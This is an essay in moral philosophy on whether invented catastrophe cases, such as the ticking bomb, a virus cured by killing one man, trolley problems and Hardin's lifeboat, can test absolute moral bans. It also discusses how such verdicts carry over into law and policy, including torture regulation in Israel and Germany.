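Absolutists need their constraint to be a basic principle rather than a rule of thumb. An absolutist who answers a catastrophe case by saying it will never happen is defending only a rule of thumb, and we can ask him what makes it a good rule. If he answers that following it saves the most lives, he is a consequentialist. Stoner and Swartwood make the same distinction about torture. A reader persuaded by the ticking bomb case has to give up the belief that torture is always wrong in principle, but she can still believe that it is overwhelmingly likely to be wrong in practice.

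One could reply that the ban is basic but applies only in our world. This makes some sense for believers such as Geach, since God could give people laws that suit the world he made. Without a lawgiver, we need another reason why the ban applies here and not elsewhere. Perhaps the reason is that killing an innocent person never saves humanity in our world. But that fact supports the ban only if killing might be permissible where it did save humanity. This claim is then the deeper principle, and an outlandish case can test it directly. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally that whenever a fact supports a principle, a further principle that doesn't depend on the fact explains why.

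The argument from purpose also doesn't apply to many catastrophe cases, because they could happen. Suppose a man is walking into a crowded airport, unaware that he has an incurable, highly contagious and always fatal virus, and a guard can stop him only by shooting him. This is extremely unlikely, but it breaks no law of nature, so a principle made for this world has to cover it. Brun's example of an unrealistic case, by contrast, is a person who splits into two.

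A case can also be improbable and still matter to a rule of thumb. If there is one chance in ten million each century that humanity's survival will depend on a single killing, then an exception for that case would save, on average,

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives a century.

The exception would be worth having unless it led to more than about 800 mistaken killings a century. It might well, since fanatics often think they are saving the world. But we would have to estimate how people would misuse the exception, and couldn't dismiss it just because the case is unlikely.

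*Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that even an impossible case can refute a theory. Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gets far more happiness out of any resource than anyone else does. Utilitarianism seems to imply that people should give it everything they have. Proving that no such creature could exist does little to answer the objection, which is that utilitarianism treats the wrong kind of fact as a decisive reason. The paper draws an analogy with a theory that permits anyone who sees a square circle to torture a child for slight pleasure. That theory is plainly false, even though nobody will ever see a square circle.

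The paper also introduces "deontology monsters", creatures with a moral obligation to violate rights, and suggests that they may threaten any theory made up of general principles. I think this goes too far, because the description of a deontology monster already contains the moral verdict, whereas Nozick described how much his monster enjoys things and left the verdict to the reader. A German paper, *Sind Gedankenexperimente in der praktischen Philosophie besonders?* ("Are thought experiments in practical philosophy special?"), would exclude such creatures with the rule that an author must not assume that different moral principles hold in different possible worlds, on the grounds that such a thought experiment would teach us nothing.

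### Judging what nobody has met

Chess offers some support for the argument from competence. Grandmasters remember positions from real games far better than other people do, but they remember random arrangements of pieces only slightly better. The blogger drmaciver, in *How to use thought experiments*, uses this finding to argue that moral skill, like any other expertise, has to be based on typical cases.

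Yet some very strange questions are easy. Brun asks how many people there would be if one person split in two, and then everyone split twice more. Anyone can work out that the answer is eight. Stoner and Swartwood imagine that a seven-legged alien with a snout lands in a spaceship and asks the way to the library, because it wants to understand human television. They ask whether we may kill and eat it to find out if it tastes good. Readers can easily answer no, even though they have never met such a creature.

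Real cases can be harder to judge than invented ones. Suppose we want to know if a killer's intention affects whether his act is permissible. McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, points out that if we compared two historical killings, irrelevant details and associations would influence us, and the killings would also differ in other ways that matter. If we invent both killings, we can make them differ only in intention.

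The argument from competence is more plausible when applied to cases that remove something our judgment relies on. If everyone who died came back to life the next morning, we might not know how wrong killing would be, because so much of what we think about killing depends on death being permanent. Death is still permanent in a case where someone could save humanity by killing one person. But readers have to accept enormous stakes and perfect certainty, and they may not be able to.

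### Killing one person to save humanity

Imagine that a virus will kill all eight billion people next week unless a doctor kills one healthy man today and uses his blood to make a cure. The man has refused. Nobody else's blood will do, and the cure is certain to work. The case is meant to test the belief that nobody may kill an innocent person without his consent, whatever the consequences. To pass Stoner and Swartwood's three tests, the case must lead readers to a definite judgment, they must stand by that judgment, and it must conflict with the belief.

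A case of Derek Parfit's shows how an example can fail to produce a definite judgment. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You could save your child by using a woman, Black, as a shield, which would destroy one of her legs. You could also save yourself, but in a way that would destroy her other leg. You believe that only saving a child could justify such an injury, so you save your child and die. Parfit expected most readers to think that you acted wrongly but didn't treat Black merely as a means. Stoner and Swartwood could not reach any verdict. They found the story too complicated, and it doesn't explain why Black refuses to sacrifice her legs.

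The virus case is much simpler, and most people in Nichols and Mallon's study could judge a similar one. But they may not have grasped what billions of deaths would mean. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The participants thought human extinction needs to be prevented, but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity and from which it can recover. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when asked about an animal species.

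*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) asked people whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years.

| Participants | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |

Presumably, few people who chose "neither" would say the same about eight billion people dying next week. They may have imagined a gradual end, or thought only about the empty world afterward. An author who wants readers to consider the deaths should therefore describe them, not just mention the survival of humanity.

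The virus case is still useful even if readers can't picture eight billion deaths. They probably give the deaths too little weight, so a reader who approves of the killing would have even more reason to approve if she could picture them. She can also check her verdict against a smaller number, such as the thousand pupils at her old school. But if a million deaths and a billion feel much the same to her, she can't use the case to decide where a threshold lies. An absolutist may suspect that the grand phrase "saving humanity" makes one man's life seem negligible. Giving the man a name and describing his last hour would be a fair test of that suspicion.

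Readers may also doubt their judgment of a case once they think about what they have to imagine. Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. He seems obviously irrational, but Stoner and Swartwood trust this reaction less after trying to imagine his life. On Monday he doesn't mind scheduling a painful operation for the next day, but on Tuesday he will hate the plan and want to escape it. They find it hard to tell whether he is irrational or callous toward a later self from whom he feels strangely cut off.

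In the virus case, readers have to imagine being sure that the killing will work and that nothing else will. Anscombe thought nobody could know this in advance. Stoner and Swartwood (*In Defense of the Trolley Method*, 2025) accept that most readers can't imagine what some cases require, but they blame whoever wrote those cases, not the method.

*Beyond Trolleyology* leaves open whether participants in experiments believe that an outcome is certain when they are told it is. It reports that people were less inclined to favor the greater good when they read that an outcome "might" happen rather than that it "will". According to *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, people are also less willing to break a moral rule when a dilemma's options and consequences are implausible, though this doesn't show which of their answers are distorted.

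If doubts about a case make people less willing to kill, those doubts can't explain why most people approve of killing one person to save billions. They might help explain why people condemn the surgeon in Transplant, whose operations always succeed. A deontologist who rejects the virus case because nobody can believe its stipulations should also put less trust in the verdict on Transplant. She could reply that people condemn the surgeon because the young man refused, whatever the odds of success. She may be right, but people don't always know what influenced their judgments.

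A judgment may also reflect prejudice. McMahan invented a woman who takes an aphrodisiac although she knows it will probably make any child she conceives disabled. He expected readers to condemn her. Elizabeth Barnes replied that the case invites questionable attitudes toward mothers, women's sexual pleasure and disabled children. Stoner and Swartwood think readers should therefore have little confidence in their verdict. In the virus case, leaving out the man's nationality and race can reduce this risk.

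Whether the verdict conflicts with the target belief depends on who the victim is. In the ticking bomb case, McMahan thinks torture would be permissible mainly because the prisoner planted the bomb and so made himself morally liable to harm. In his view, the thousands of potential victims distract us from this. He imagines instead that the prisoner's subordinates are torturing one innocent person at a secret location, and thinks it could still be permissible to torture the prisoner to find the place, even if his torture had to be worse than the victim's. If that is right, someone can approve of torture in the ticking bomb case and still believe that nobody may ever torture the innocent. The man in the virus case threatens nobody, so approving of his death conflicts with the target belief.

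McMahan also points out that some absolute bans have real counterexamples. The journalist Christopher Hitchens had professionals waterboard him so he could write about it. If torture is wrong without exception, they acted wrongly, which McMahan finds absurd. An absolutist can add "without consent" to the principle, as in the target belief in the virus case. But the absolutist must then accept that the original principle was too broad, and can't object that the counterexample was unrealistic.

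The virus case won't persuade an absolutist who thinks the doctor may not kill the man, but it may change the mind of someone who accepted the ban without considering how many people could die because of it.

### Davis's limits on imaginary cases

Davis (2012), in *Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, argues that the limits on what we can imagine generally depend on what the case is for. He identifies nine uses. One is rhetorical. Three are meant to prove something, by serving as a counterexample, showing that something is possible, or establishing a pattern. The other five help people think, for example by illustrating an idea or helping them map their own commitments. Davis considers some uses more or less unobjectionable but thinks others need special care or should be avoided. He is especially concerned about defenses of torture and also thinks philosophers should have been more cautious with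 Thomson's violinist.

One of Davis's limits is a ban on impossible content. Altman (2012), in *On the Uses and Disadvantages of the Ticking Bomb Case for Life*, replies that the ticking bomb case can respect it. The author need only suppose that torture *could* produce the information, and can drop the guarantee that it will. (Altman still rejects the case on practical grounds.)

We can change the virus case in the same way by giving the cure only a 1% chance of working. Killing the man would still save 80 million people on average. This version is easier to believe but harder to judge, because the doctor will probably kill a man without saving anyone. Some readers who were sure about the original case will hesitate, and if enough of them do, the revised case won't produce the definite judgment a counterexample needs.

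According to Brun, Davis also argues that we should rely on how we act in real situations instead of on our verdicts about imaginary ones. Altman agrees that responses to actual events map our commitments better, but thinks that imaginary events can reveal our intuitions too. Brun objects that our actions are no more reliably right than our stated judgments. A man who walks every morning past someone who needs help hasn't thereby discovered that he owes her nothing. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether to kill one person to save humanity, so we have almost no conduct to rely on.

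### Whether strange cases damage understanding

In *Moral understanding and moral illusions*, Wilkenfeld (2020) argues that people who ignore strange cases might understand ethics better than those who focus on them. On his account, we understand a subject to the extent that we can compress useful information about it and unpack it efficiently. For example, someone who knows the rule that generates a long list of numbers understands the list better than someone who has memorized it. Wilkenfeld thinks that our moral judgments match the moral truth only roughly, so a theory that fits all of them will also fit the mistakes, which statisticians call overfitting.

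A simple example shows the problem. Suppose that the correct judgment about each case in a series is just its number, so the correct judgments lie on the line *y* = *x*. We judge cases 1, 2 and 3 correctly, but case 6 is so strange that we give it 0 instead of 6. The following curve fits all four judgments:

*y* = *x* − 0.1(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3).

For cases 4 and 5, which are more ordinary than case 6, the curve gives 3.4 and 2.6 instead of the correct values, 4 and 5. Someone who ignored case 6 and drew a straight line through the other three points would have judged every case correctly. Kamm's verdict on the trolley that a bystander turns twice may be mistaken, like the judgment about case 6, since Norcross found nobody who shared her verdict. A principle that she complicated to fit it could give worse answers about other cases.

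But the example works only because we know the judgment about case 6 is wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Navigators could safely ignore the difference, but it turned out to be evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Wilkenfeld therefore needs a reason to think our judgments about strange cases are mistaken. That is easier to believe about a complicated case that people disagree about than about the virus case, which is simple and which many people would judge the same way.

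The blogger drmaciver accepts that we should base our everyday moral skill on typical cases, but thinks Wilkenfeld's paper fails to make its point against strange ones. Foot used strange cases to test whether the doctrine of double effect holds as generally as its defenders thought, and mathematicians look for odd counterexamples when someone makes a false universal claim.

Knowing fewer arguments may still help people act well. The philosopher Maria Waggoner argues that we understand a moral question more deeply when we grasp more of the reasons for and against an act, and that this deeper understanding can make it harder to do what is right. A soldier who has studied every argument for killing prisoners may hesitate to refuse an order to kill them, while one who knows only that it is murder refuses at once. This is a good reason to teach soldiers a simple rule, but whoever chooses the rule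 needs to know the arguments on both sides.

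## Whether verdicts on invented cases carry over to real decisions

People who write rules for soldiers, doctors or drivers have to allow for haste, error and missing information, which thought experiments usually leave out. So someone can judge an invented case correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do in real life.

The philosopher James Wilson described this problem in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments* (2016), using two terms from experimental science. A thought experiment has internal validity if it isolates the feature that its author meant to test. It has external validity if the result holds elsewhere. Footbridge, for example, is a flawed test of whether we may use a man's body to stop a trolley, because the physical push also affects people's verdicts. A version with a trapdoor instead of a push is a better test. But even a perfect version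 might be of very little help to a hospital manager dividing a budget among wards.

Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, applies the same distinction but defends invented cases. He imagines an experiment in which people read a candidate's election address and see a photograph, and the experimenters change only the candidate's hair color. Hair color might affect how people in the laboratory say they would vote but make no difference in a real campaign, where voters have much more information.

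Dowding thinks the degree of validity a case needs depends on how its author uses it. Thomson compared Bystander with Transplant to find out why people judge them differently. That comparison can be useful even though some people condemn the bystander. Disagreement is a much bigger problem for an author who rests a universal principle on a single verdict.

One of Dowding's examples is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Virtually all of Haidt's subjects condemned them, but many gave reasons that Haidt had ruled out, such as harm to a child. Dowding says that we can learn nothing about real siblings from the story, because contraception can fail, secrets get out and nobody can be sure of the psychological effects. He adds that one might say the same of every case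 that stipulates certainty.

This goes a little too far. A reader who still condemns the siblings after accepting every stipulation learns that her objection to incest isn't only about its risks. That remains true when she thinks about real families, though there she can't assume that nobody will get hurt.

Physicists also reason from unreal assumptions. The principle of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction, but engineers can calculate how far a real lever will depart from it. Dowding thinks we can rarely do this with stories unless they have a structure we can write down. He takes an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a patient needs one doctor, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to sew her up. If only one of them acts, she is worse off than if neither does.

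Suppose the outcome is worth 100 if both doctors act, 0 if neither does and −10 if only one does. If Slice thinks that Patch will turn up with probability *p*, operating is better than doing nothing when

100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means when *p* is greater than 1/11. We can therefore say exactly how the answer changes once Slice is unsure about Patch. Nobody can do this for Transplant, because philosophers have no agreed measure of how much the young man's refusal counts.

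### Certainty and risk

The Stanford law professor Barbara Fried (2012) thinks stipulated certainty has badly misled philosophers. In *What does matter?*, she lists four features that trolley cases share: the agent knows the consequences of each option for certain, the agents are individuals and not institutions, the victims are identifiable people close by, and the choice comes only once. She argues that principles built on such cases can't help with useful activity that puts unknown people at some risk, though such activity causes virtually all harm outside crime.

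In Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, Fried uses driving as an example. Fewer cyclists and pedestrians would die with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour than with a limit of 55, and fewer still with a limit of 10. No limit eliminates the risk, yet nobody thinks we should ban driving. Legal philosophers usually say that people must drive without negligence. Fried replies that when they explain negligence, they always end up weighing the harm to others against the burden of avoiding it, which is the utilitarian method they had rejected.

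Her point about scale is easy to show with numbers. Suppose a million drivers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian this year. Each of them can reasonably expect to kill nobody. But the chance that none of them will kill anybody is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A government that permits driving is therefore almost as sure that innocent people will die as Thomson's surgeon is, and it should expect about ten deaths. If the certainty of a death were what made the surgeon's act wrong, it would be hard to defend the government.

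A deontologist can answer that the surgeon wrongs the young man by taking his organs, whereas a driver has no need to use a pedestrian's body. This distinguishes driving from Transplant, but it doesn't determine what the speed limit should be.

Donohue (2021), in *Barbara H. Fried, Facing Up to Scarcity*, a review of Fried's 2020 book, suggests that a deontologist might consider whether anyone knows yet who will be harmed. When a pedestrian steps in front of an ambulance, she can reasonably insist that the driver brake. But before anyone knows who will be in the road, everybody might reasonably accept a rule that lets ambulances drive fast and puts each of them at slight risk. Suppose that fast ambulances kill one pedestrian a year in a city of a million people and save five patients. Each resident then has a one in a million chance a year of being killed by an ambulance and a five in a million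 chance of being saved by one. She can support the rule and still insist that a driver who sees her in the road must stop, even with five patients on board.

Fried's problem returns when the risks are unequal. A young man who walks to work along the ambulances' main route may face more danger from the rule than he gains in protection, and someone has to decide how much risk to him is acceptable for the sake of the patients. Donohue agrees that the theories Fried examines can't yet answer such questions, but denies she has shown that every theory without aggregation must fail to answer them. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023), a chapter in the collection *The Trolley Problem*, offers a framework for answering these questions.

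In *Facing Up to Scarcity*, another review of the same book, Vallentyne objects to Fried's remedy. He agrees that simple cases alone justify almost no moral principle, but says that hardly any philosopher thinks otherwise and that most also consult real cases and general principles. An author can manipulate a description of a real case too, and Vallentyne, like McMahan, thinks that invented cases make it easier to see which factor matters. He would add more cases of every kind and discard none.

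Fried can't reject verdicts about cases altogether, because she relies on one herself when she assumes that banning driving would be absurd. Her complaint about emphasis is stronger. She thinks trolley cases make it seem that we face tragic choices only in bizarre emergencies, and can avoid them by doing nothing. But a country that funds cancer research instead of early childhood prevention has chosen whom to help, and so has a country that leaves last year's budget unchanged.

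### Missing background

In his 2011 commentary on Parfit's *On What Matters*, the Kant scholar Allen Wood objected that trolley cases leave out facts that would be decisive in real life. Wood argued that bystanders should not touch railway switches and that the law should keep them away. The people on one track may have a right to be there while those on the other are trespassing, and somebody was responsible for the brakes. Without such facts, readers have little to go on except the number of lives, and Wood thought it was usually a mistake to see a choice only in those terms.

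Anthropologists have made similar complaints. Heywood and Reed (2023), in *Off the Rails*, report Webb Keane's objection that these stories cover a very short time and focus on one person. They answer that the purpose of such a case is to leave things out. They cite Joshua Greene, who says nobody intended trolley problems to stand in for real transport emergencies, and note that some recent versions include detailed calculations of risk.

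An author can also supply the missing background, as Thomson did with the mayor who had promised picnickers a safe track. Her variation supports Wood's claim that people's entitlements matter, but she used an invented case to make the point.

Wood's objection is more damaging to someone who takes practical advice from the bare case. A railway company that wants to prevent deaths should install better brakes and an alarm that workers can hear. Thomson's readers learn something about killing and letting die but nothing about running a railway, because her case begins when the brakes have already failed and nobody can warn the workmen, which is too late for either measure.

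### High stakes and faceless agents

Crain (2023) argues in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* that trolley cases ignore most of moral life because they concern life and death. He adds that their anonymous agents lead readers to imagine a particular kind of person and leave others out, and that the cases present each decision as isolated, fully conscious and free from influence. According to PsyPost's summary, *Three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy*, his examples are that most people spend far more time on kindness and civic duties than on choosing who will die, that readers may picture the agent as a young, able-bodied man, and that habits or physical surroundings can affect a choice without the person noticing.

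Stoner and Swartwood reply that philosophers use invented cases to test beliefs, not to model decisions. They compare these cases to randomized trials in medicine. Researchers use a trial to learn whether a cancer drug works, and a doctor uses the result when she plans treatment with a patient. It would be absurd for her to reject the trial because it doesn't resemble a conversation in her office.

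One of Peter Unger's cases illustrates how an extreme story can bear on ordinary life. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti and parked it beyond a railroad siding. A train is heading for a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the train into his car. He lets the child die. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous, including people who believed that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers. Someone who gives up that belief may plan her monthly budget differently, even though she will never face Bob's choice.

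Extreme cases can make a problem clearer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people think that switching to the remaining door makes no difference. Stoner and Swartwood suggest imagining a hundred doors, of which the host opens 98, which makes it obvious that the contestant should switch.

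The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we can prove that both versions of the game work the same way. With *n* doors, if the host opens all but one of the others, switching wins with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2/3 for three doors and 99/100 for a hundred. Nobody has a proof that Bob's choice works the same way as a monthly budget. Dowding raises this difficulty about Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If a child were drowning there every day, it might be better to persuade other people to help build a fence. Bob's case likewise refutes the belief that we never owe strangers a great deal, but it doesn't show how much we owe when there will always be another child to save.

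Stoner and Swartwood use a parody to answer the objection that agents in thought experiments are faceless. They turn Thomson's surgeon into Sara, a divorced mother of two with student loans and a difficult relationship with her parents, and ask whether she should murder a bystander to save five patients. Her biography is plainly irrelevant to the question. But they report that their students sometimes add details from their own lives that reverse the verdict a case's author wanted, and they blame the author for describing the case in too little detail. That is fair, although an author who tests cases only on like-minded colleagues may never discover the problem.

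They respond to the remaining worry, that students will think ethics is only about emergencies, by calling for a better explanation of the method. Their medical analogy also shows that much work remains after a belief has passed its test. Doctors know that a drug may act differently in patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial, and they have ways of finding out whether it does. Philosophers have no comparable way to check whether a verdict about Bob's railway also applies to a family's finances.

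### Trolleys and drones

In *Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies*, published on the Blog of the APA, Berkeley law professor Christopher Kutz accuses modern moral philosophy of complicity in the American military's killing of civilians by remote warfare.

Kutz criticizes philosophers who, influenced by Thomson and Nozick, have revised the ethics of war over the last two decades. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides may fight each other but may not deliberately attack civilians. The revisionists instead treat a war as a great many individual attacks and acts of self-defense. They start with invented cases in which either you or an attacker must die, then consider people who help the attacker less directly. Kutz says they end up endorsing killing taxpayers, whose money supports an army, and Red Cross workers, who unintentionally make further attacks possible.

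Kutz's evidence that this affected real wars is thin. He points out that the theory became popular while powerful states were fighting with drones and small teams of killers, and that the military academy at West Point requires cadets to study trolley problems. He also cites an American drone strike that killed ten Afghans, seven of them children. None of this shows that an official approved a strike because of a philosopher's example, and Kutz doesn't say what cadets conclude from the trolley cases. The legal memos that the Obama administration eventually released rely on Congress's 2001 authorization of force and on the law of war.

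Officers also did not need revisionist theory to excuse such deaths because, as Kutz acknowledges, the traditional view already permits soldiers to kill some civilians as a side effect of attacking a legitimate target. The revisionists are often more restrictive. McMahan, one of the best known, argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause may not kill even enemy soldiers, and he would keep the laws that protect civilians. Others deny that taxpayers contribute enough to lose their protection.

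Kutz is more convincing about a habit of mind. The Americans who ordered the Afghan strike mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. An author can stipulate who a man is and how many people his death will save, but an officer watching a screen has only evidence and can be wrong about both. An officer who forgets this is dangerous even if he doesn't know the trolley problem.

### The ticking bomb

People have openly used one invented case to argue for changing the law. In it, a bomb will soon kill thousands of people in a city, the police have caught the man who planted it, and only torture will make him say where it is. Stoner and Swartwood use this case to argue that torture is not always wrong in principle, but they call it a gross abuse to conclude that governments should have torture as an option. The table shows why these two claims are so different.

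| What the author stipulates | What officials usually have |
|---|---|
| There is a bomb, and it will soon go off | A report that may be false or out of date |
| The prisoner knows where it is | A suspect who may know something |
| Torture will make him tell the truth in time | A man who may lie, hold out or have nothing to tell |
| Nothing else will work | Searches, evacuation, informers and ordinary questioning |
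| One official acts once | Trained interrogators, with doctors, lawyers and superiors behind them |
| Nobody else is affected | Wrongly tortured suspects, angry communities and reprisals |

In 1978 Henry Shue conceded that torture might in theory be justified, but he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He gave up this moderate position in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), where he argued that the ticking bomb story adds ideal features, such as having the right man and getting the truth promptly, and leaves out unpleasant ones, above all the institution that torture needs. Someone has to train the torturers and keep them in practice, and an organization that does this won't use them only in one perfect emergency.

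David Luban, a legal philosopher, made a related argument in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). The story makes torture look like a single decision by a reluctant, decent official. Luban wrote that real torture is a practice with its own culture, in which people come to regard more and more as normal. He also asked what follows if officials are not certain who knows about the bomb. If they may torture a man who knows, may they torture one who probably knows, or fifty people of whom one knows?

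We can put rough numbers on his question. Suppose that officials torture 100 suspects under a legal exception. There really is a bomb in half of the cases, and in 40% of those the suspect knows where it is. Torture gets the truth in time from a fifth of those who know, and in a quarter of these successes nothing else would have worked. The number of explosions that torture prevents is then

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.

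Only 20 of the 100 suspects knew where a real bomb was, so officials tortured 80 people who had nothing to tell them.

This does not by itself defeat the case for an exception. If the one bomb would have killed 1,000 people, the torture saved ten lives per suspect, and a consequentialist who counted nothing else might approve. But she would also have to count the damage that Shue and Luban describe. McMahan's argument that a bomber makes himself liable to torture does not support torturing the 80, since they planted no bomb.

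Defenders of an exception believe the law could improve these odds. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the law professor Alan Dershowitz argued that officials who believe they face a ticking bomb will use torture whatever the law says. He proposed requiring them to get a warrant from a judge, which would record who made the decision and, he thought, reduce the amount of torture. Mirko Bagaric and Julie Clarke also defended legal regulation in 2005. They would weigh the number of lives at risk, how soon the harm will happen, what other means could prevent it, how guilty the suspect is and how likely he is to have the information.

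If judges were careful enough that 90% of the cases they approved involved a bomb, and 90% of the suspects in those cases knew where it was, torturing 100 people would prevent about four explosions, and 19 of those people would suffer for nothing. But a judge with an hour to decide will hear only what the police choose to tell her. Good evidence about a plot, such as a recorded telephone call, may also help the police find the bomb without torture.

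Israel's experience supports Shue and Luban. In 1987 the official commission that Moore discussed accepted that interrogators could use moderate physical pressure on suspected terrorists. In 1998 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated, or at least 850 people a year. That figure comes from a critic of the policy, and the commission did not require warrants. Still, the policy began as a limited permission, and very few of those prisoners can have known about a bomb that was about to go off.

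### Hardin's lifeboat

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin went further and drew policy from a survival dilemma. In two articles in 1974, he compared each rich country to a lifeboat and the world's poor to people swimming around it. The boat carries fifty people and has room for ten more, but a hundred swimmers want to get in. If the fifty let everyone in, the boat sinks and everyone drowns. If they let ten in, they lose their margin of safety and have to choose which ten. Hardin recommended letting nobody in and guarding against boarding parties.

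His inference to policy has roughly these steps:

1. A rich country, like a lifeboat, can support only a limited number of people.
2. If it tried to help everyone in need, it would be ruined and nobody would benefit.
3. If it helped only some, it would give up the reserves that keep it safe.
4. So it should refuse, which means restricting immigration and ending food aid.

The conclusion doesn't follow even in the boat. Suppose that the fifty are safe by themselves, and that ten more passengers would create a probability *r* that the boat sinks with everyone in it. Taking the ten saves more people on average as long as

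60 × (1 − *r*) > 50,

which means as long as *r* is below 1/6. Hardin gives no reason to think the danger is that high. The people in the boat may have a prerogative to refuse even a smaller risk, but a prerogative would only permit them to keep the swimmers out. It wouldn't show that they would be wrong to let ten of them in.

The comparison with countries is worse, because a country that sends food abroad doesn't take anyone aboard, so the limit on seats has nothing to do with food aid. A country's capacity also isn't fixed, since immigrants produce food and housing as well as using them. Hardin's case against aid depends on a separate prediction, that feeding poor countries lets their populations grow until even more people starve, and if that were true, he could make his case without the lifeboat. But women worldwide had about 4.5 children each when he was writing and have fewer than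 2.5 now. In Bangladesh, which received a great deal of aid, the figure fell from nearly seven to about two. These declines refute the idea that people saved from starvation by others will go on having large families, though they don't prove that aid lowers birth rates.

Hardin also begins his story when the swimmers are already in the water, so a reader can't ask how they got there. Heywood and Reed describe an essay by the anthropologist Liana Chua and colleagues that takes the opposite approach. Conservation workers in Borneo were moving caged orangutans upriver and had fitted floats to the cages. A villager remarked that only the orangutans seemed to have life jackets. Chua and colleagues then examine who made such decisions and what gave them the right.

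In *Lifeboat Earth* (1975), the philosopher Onora O'Neill changed the lifeboat story so that the boat carries enough food and water for everyone, but some passengers keep it from the rest. She argued that these passengers would be killing the people who died, and that the world was more like this boat than one without enough for everyone. So the same kind of story can support either policy, depending on how much food the author puts in the boat. How much food the world has and who controls it are questions for economists and historians.

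### Single acts and standing rules

McMahan believes that it could be right to torture a man who had planted a bomb, and also that the law should forbid torture without exception. These views are consistent, because a legislature that permits torture permits it for everyone who will ever hold a certain job, including people who are cruel, frightened or mistaken, and nearly all of them will believe that their own case is the exceptional one. A legislature can learn from the verdict on the ticking bomb what harm a ban might allow if every stipulation were true, but not how often that will happen or how often officials will wrongly think it has.

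The difference can also favor the more permissive rule. A city may let its ambulances drive fast, knowing that somebody will eventually die, although no driver may run down a pedestrian he can see. In both examples, turning the verdict on a single act into a general rule would produce a bad rule.

A legislature that bans torture still has to decide what should happen to an official who breaks the ban for a good reason. Shue argued in 1978 that torture should remain illegal, so that anyone who used it would have to defend himself in court. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar position in 1999, when it outlawed the security service's methods but said that an interrogator who was prosecuted might plead necessity.

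German courts faced this problem in a case unusually close to the philosophers' story. In 2002 a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and the police arrested him after he collected the ransom. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, believed the boy might still be alive and ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. Gäfgen told them within minutes where the boy was, but he had already killed him. A court convicted both policemen but gave them only suspended fines. Officers who expect such light penalties have, in effect, an exception that German law denies them, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the penalties were too light to deter others.
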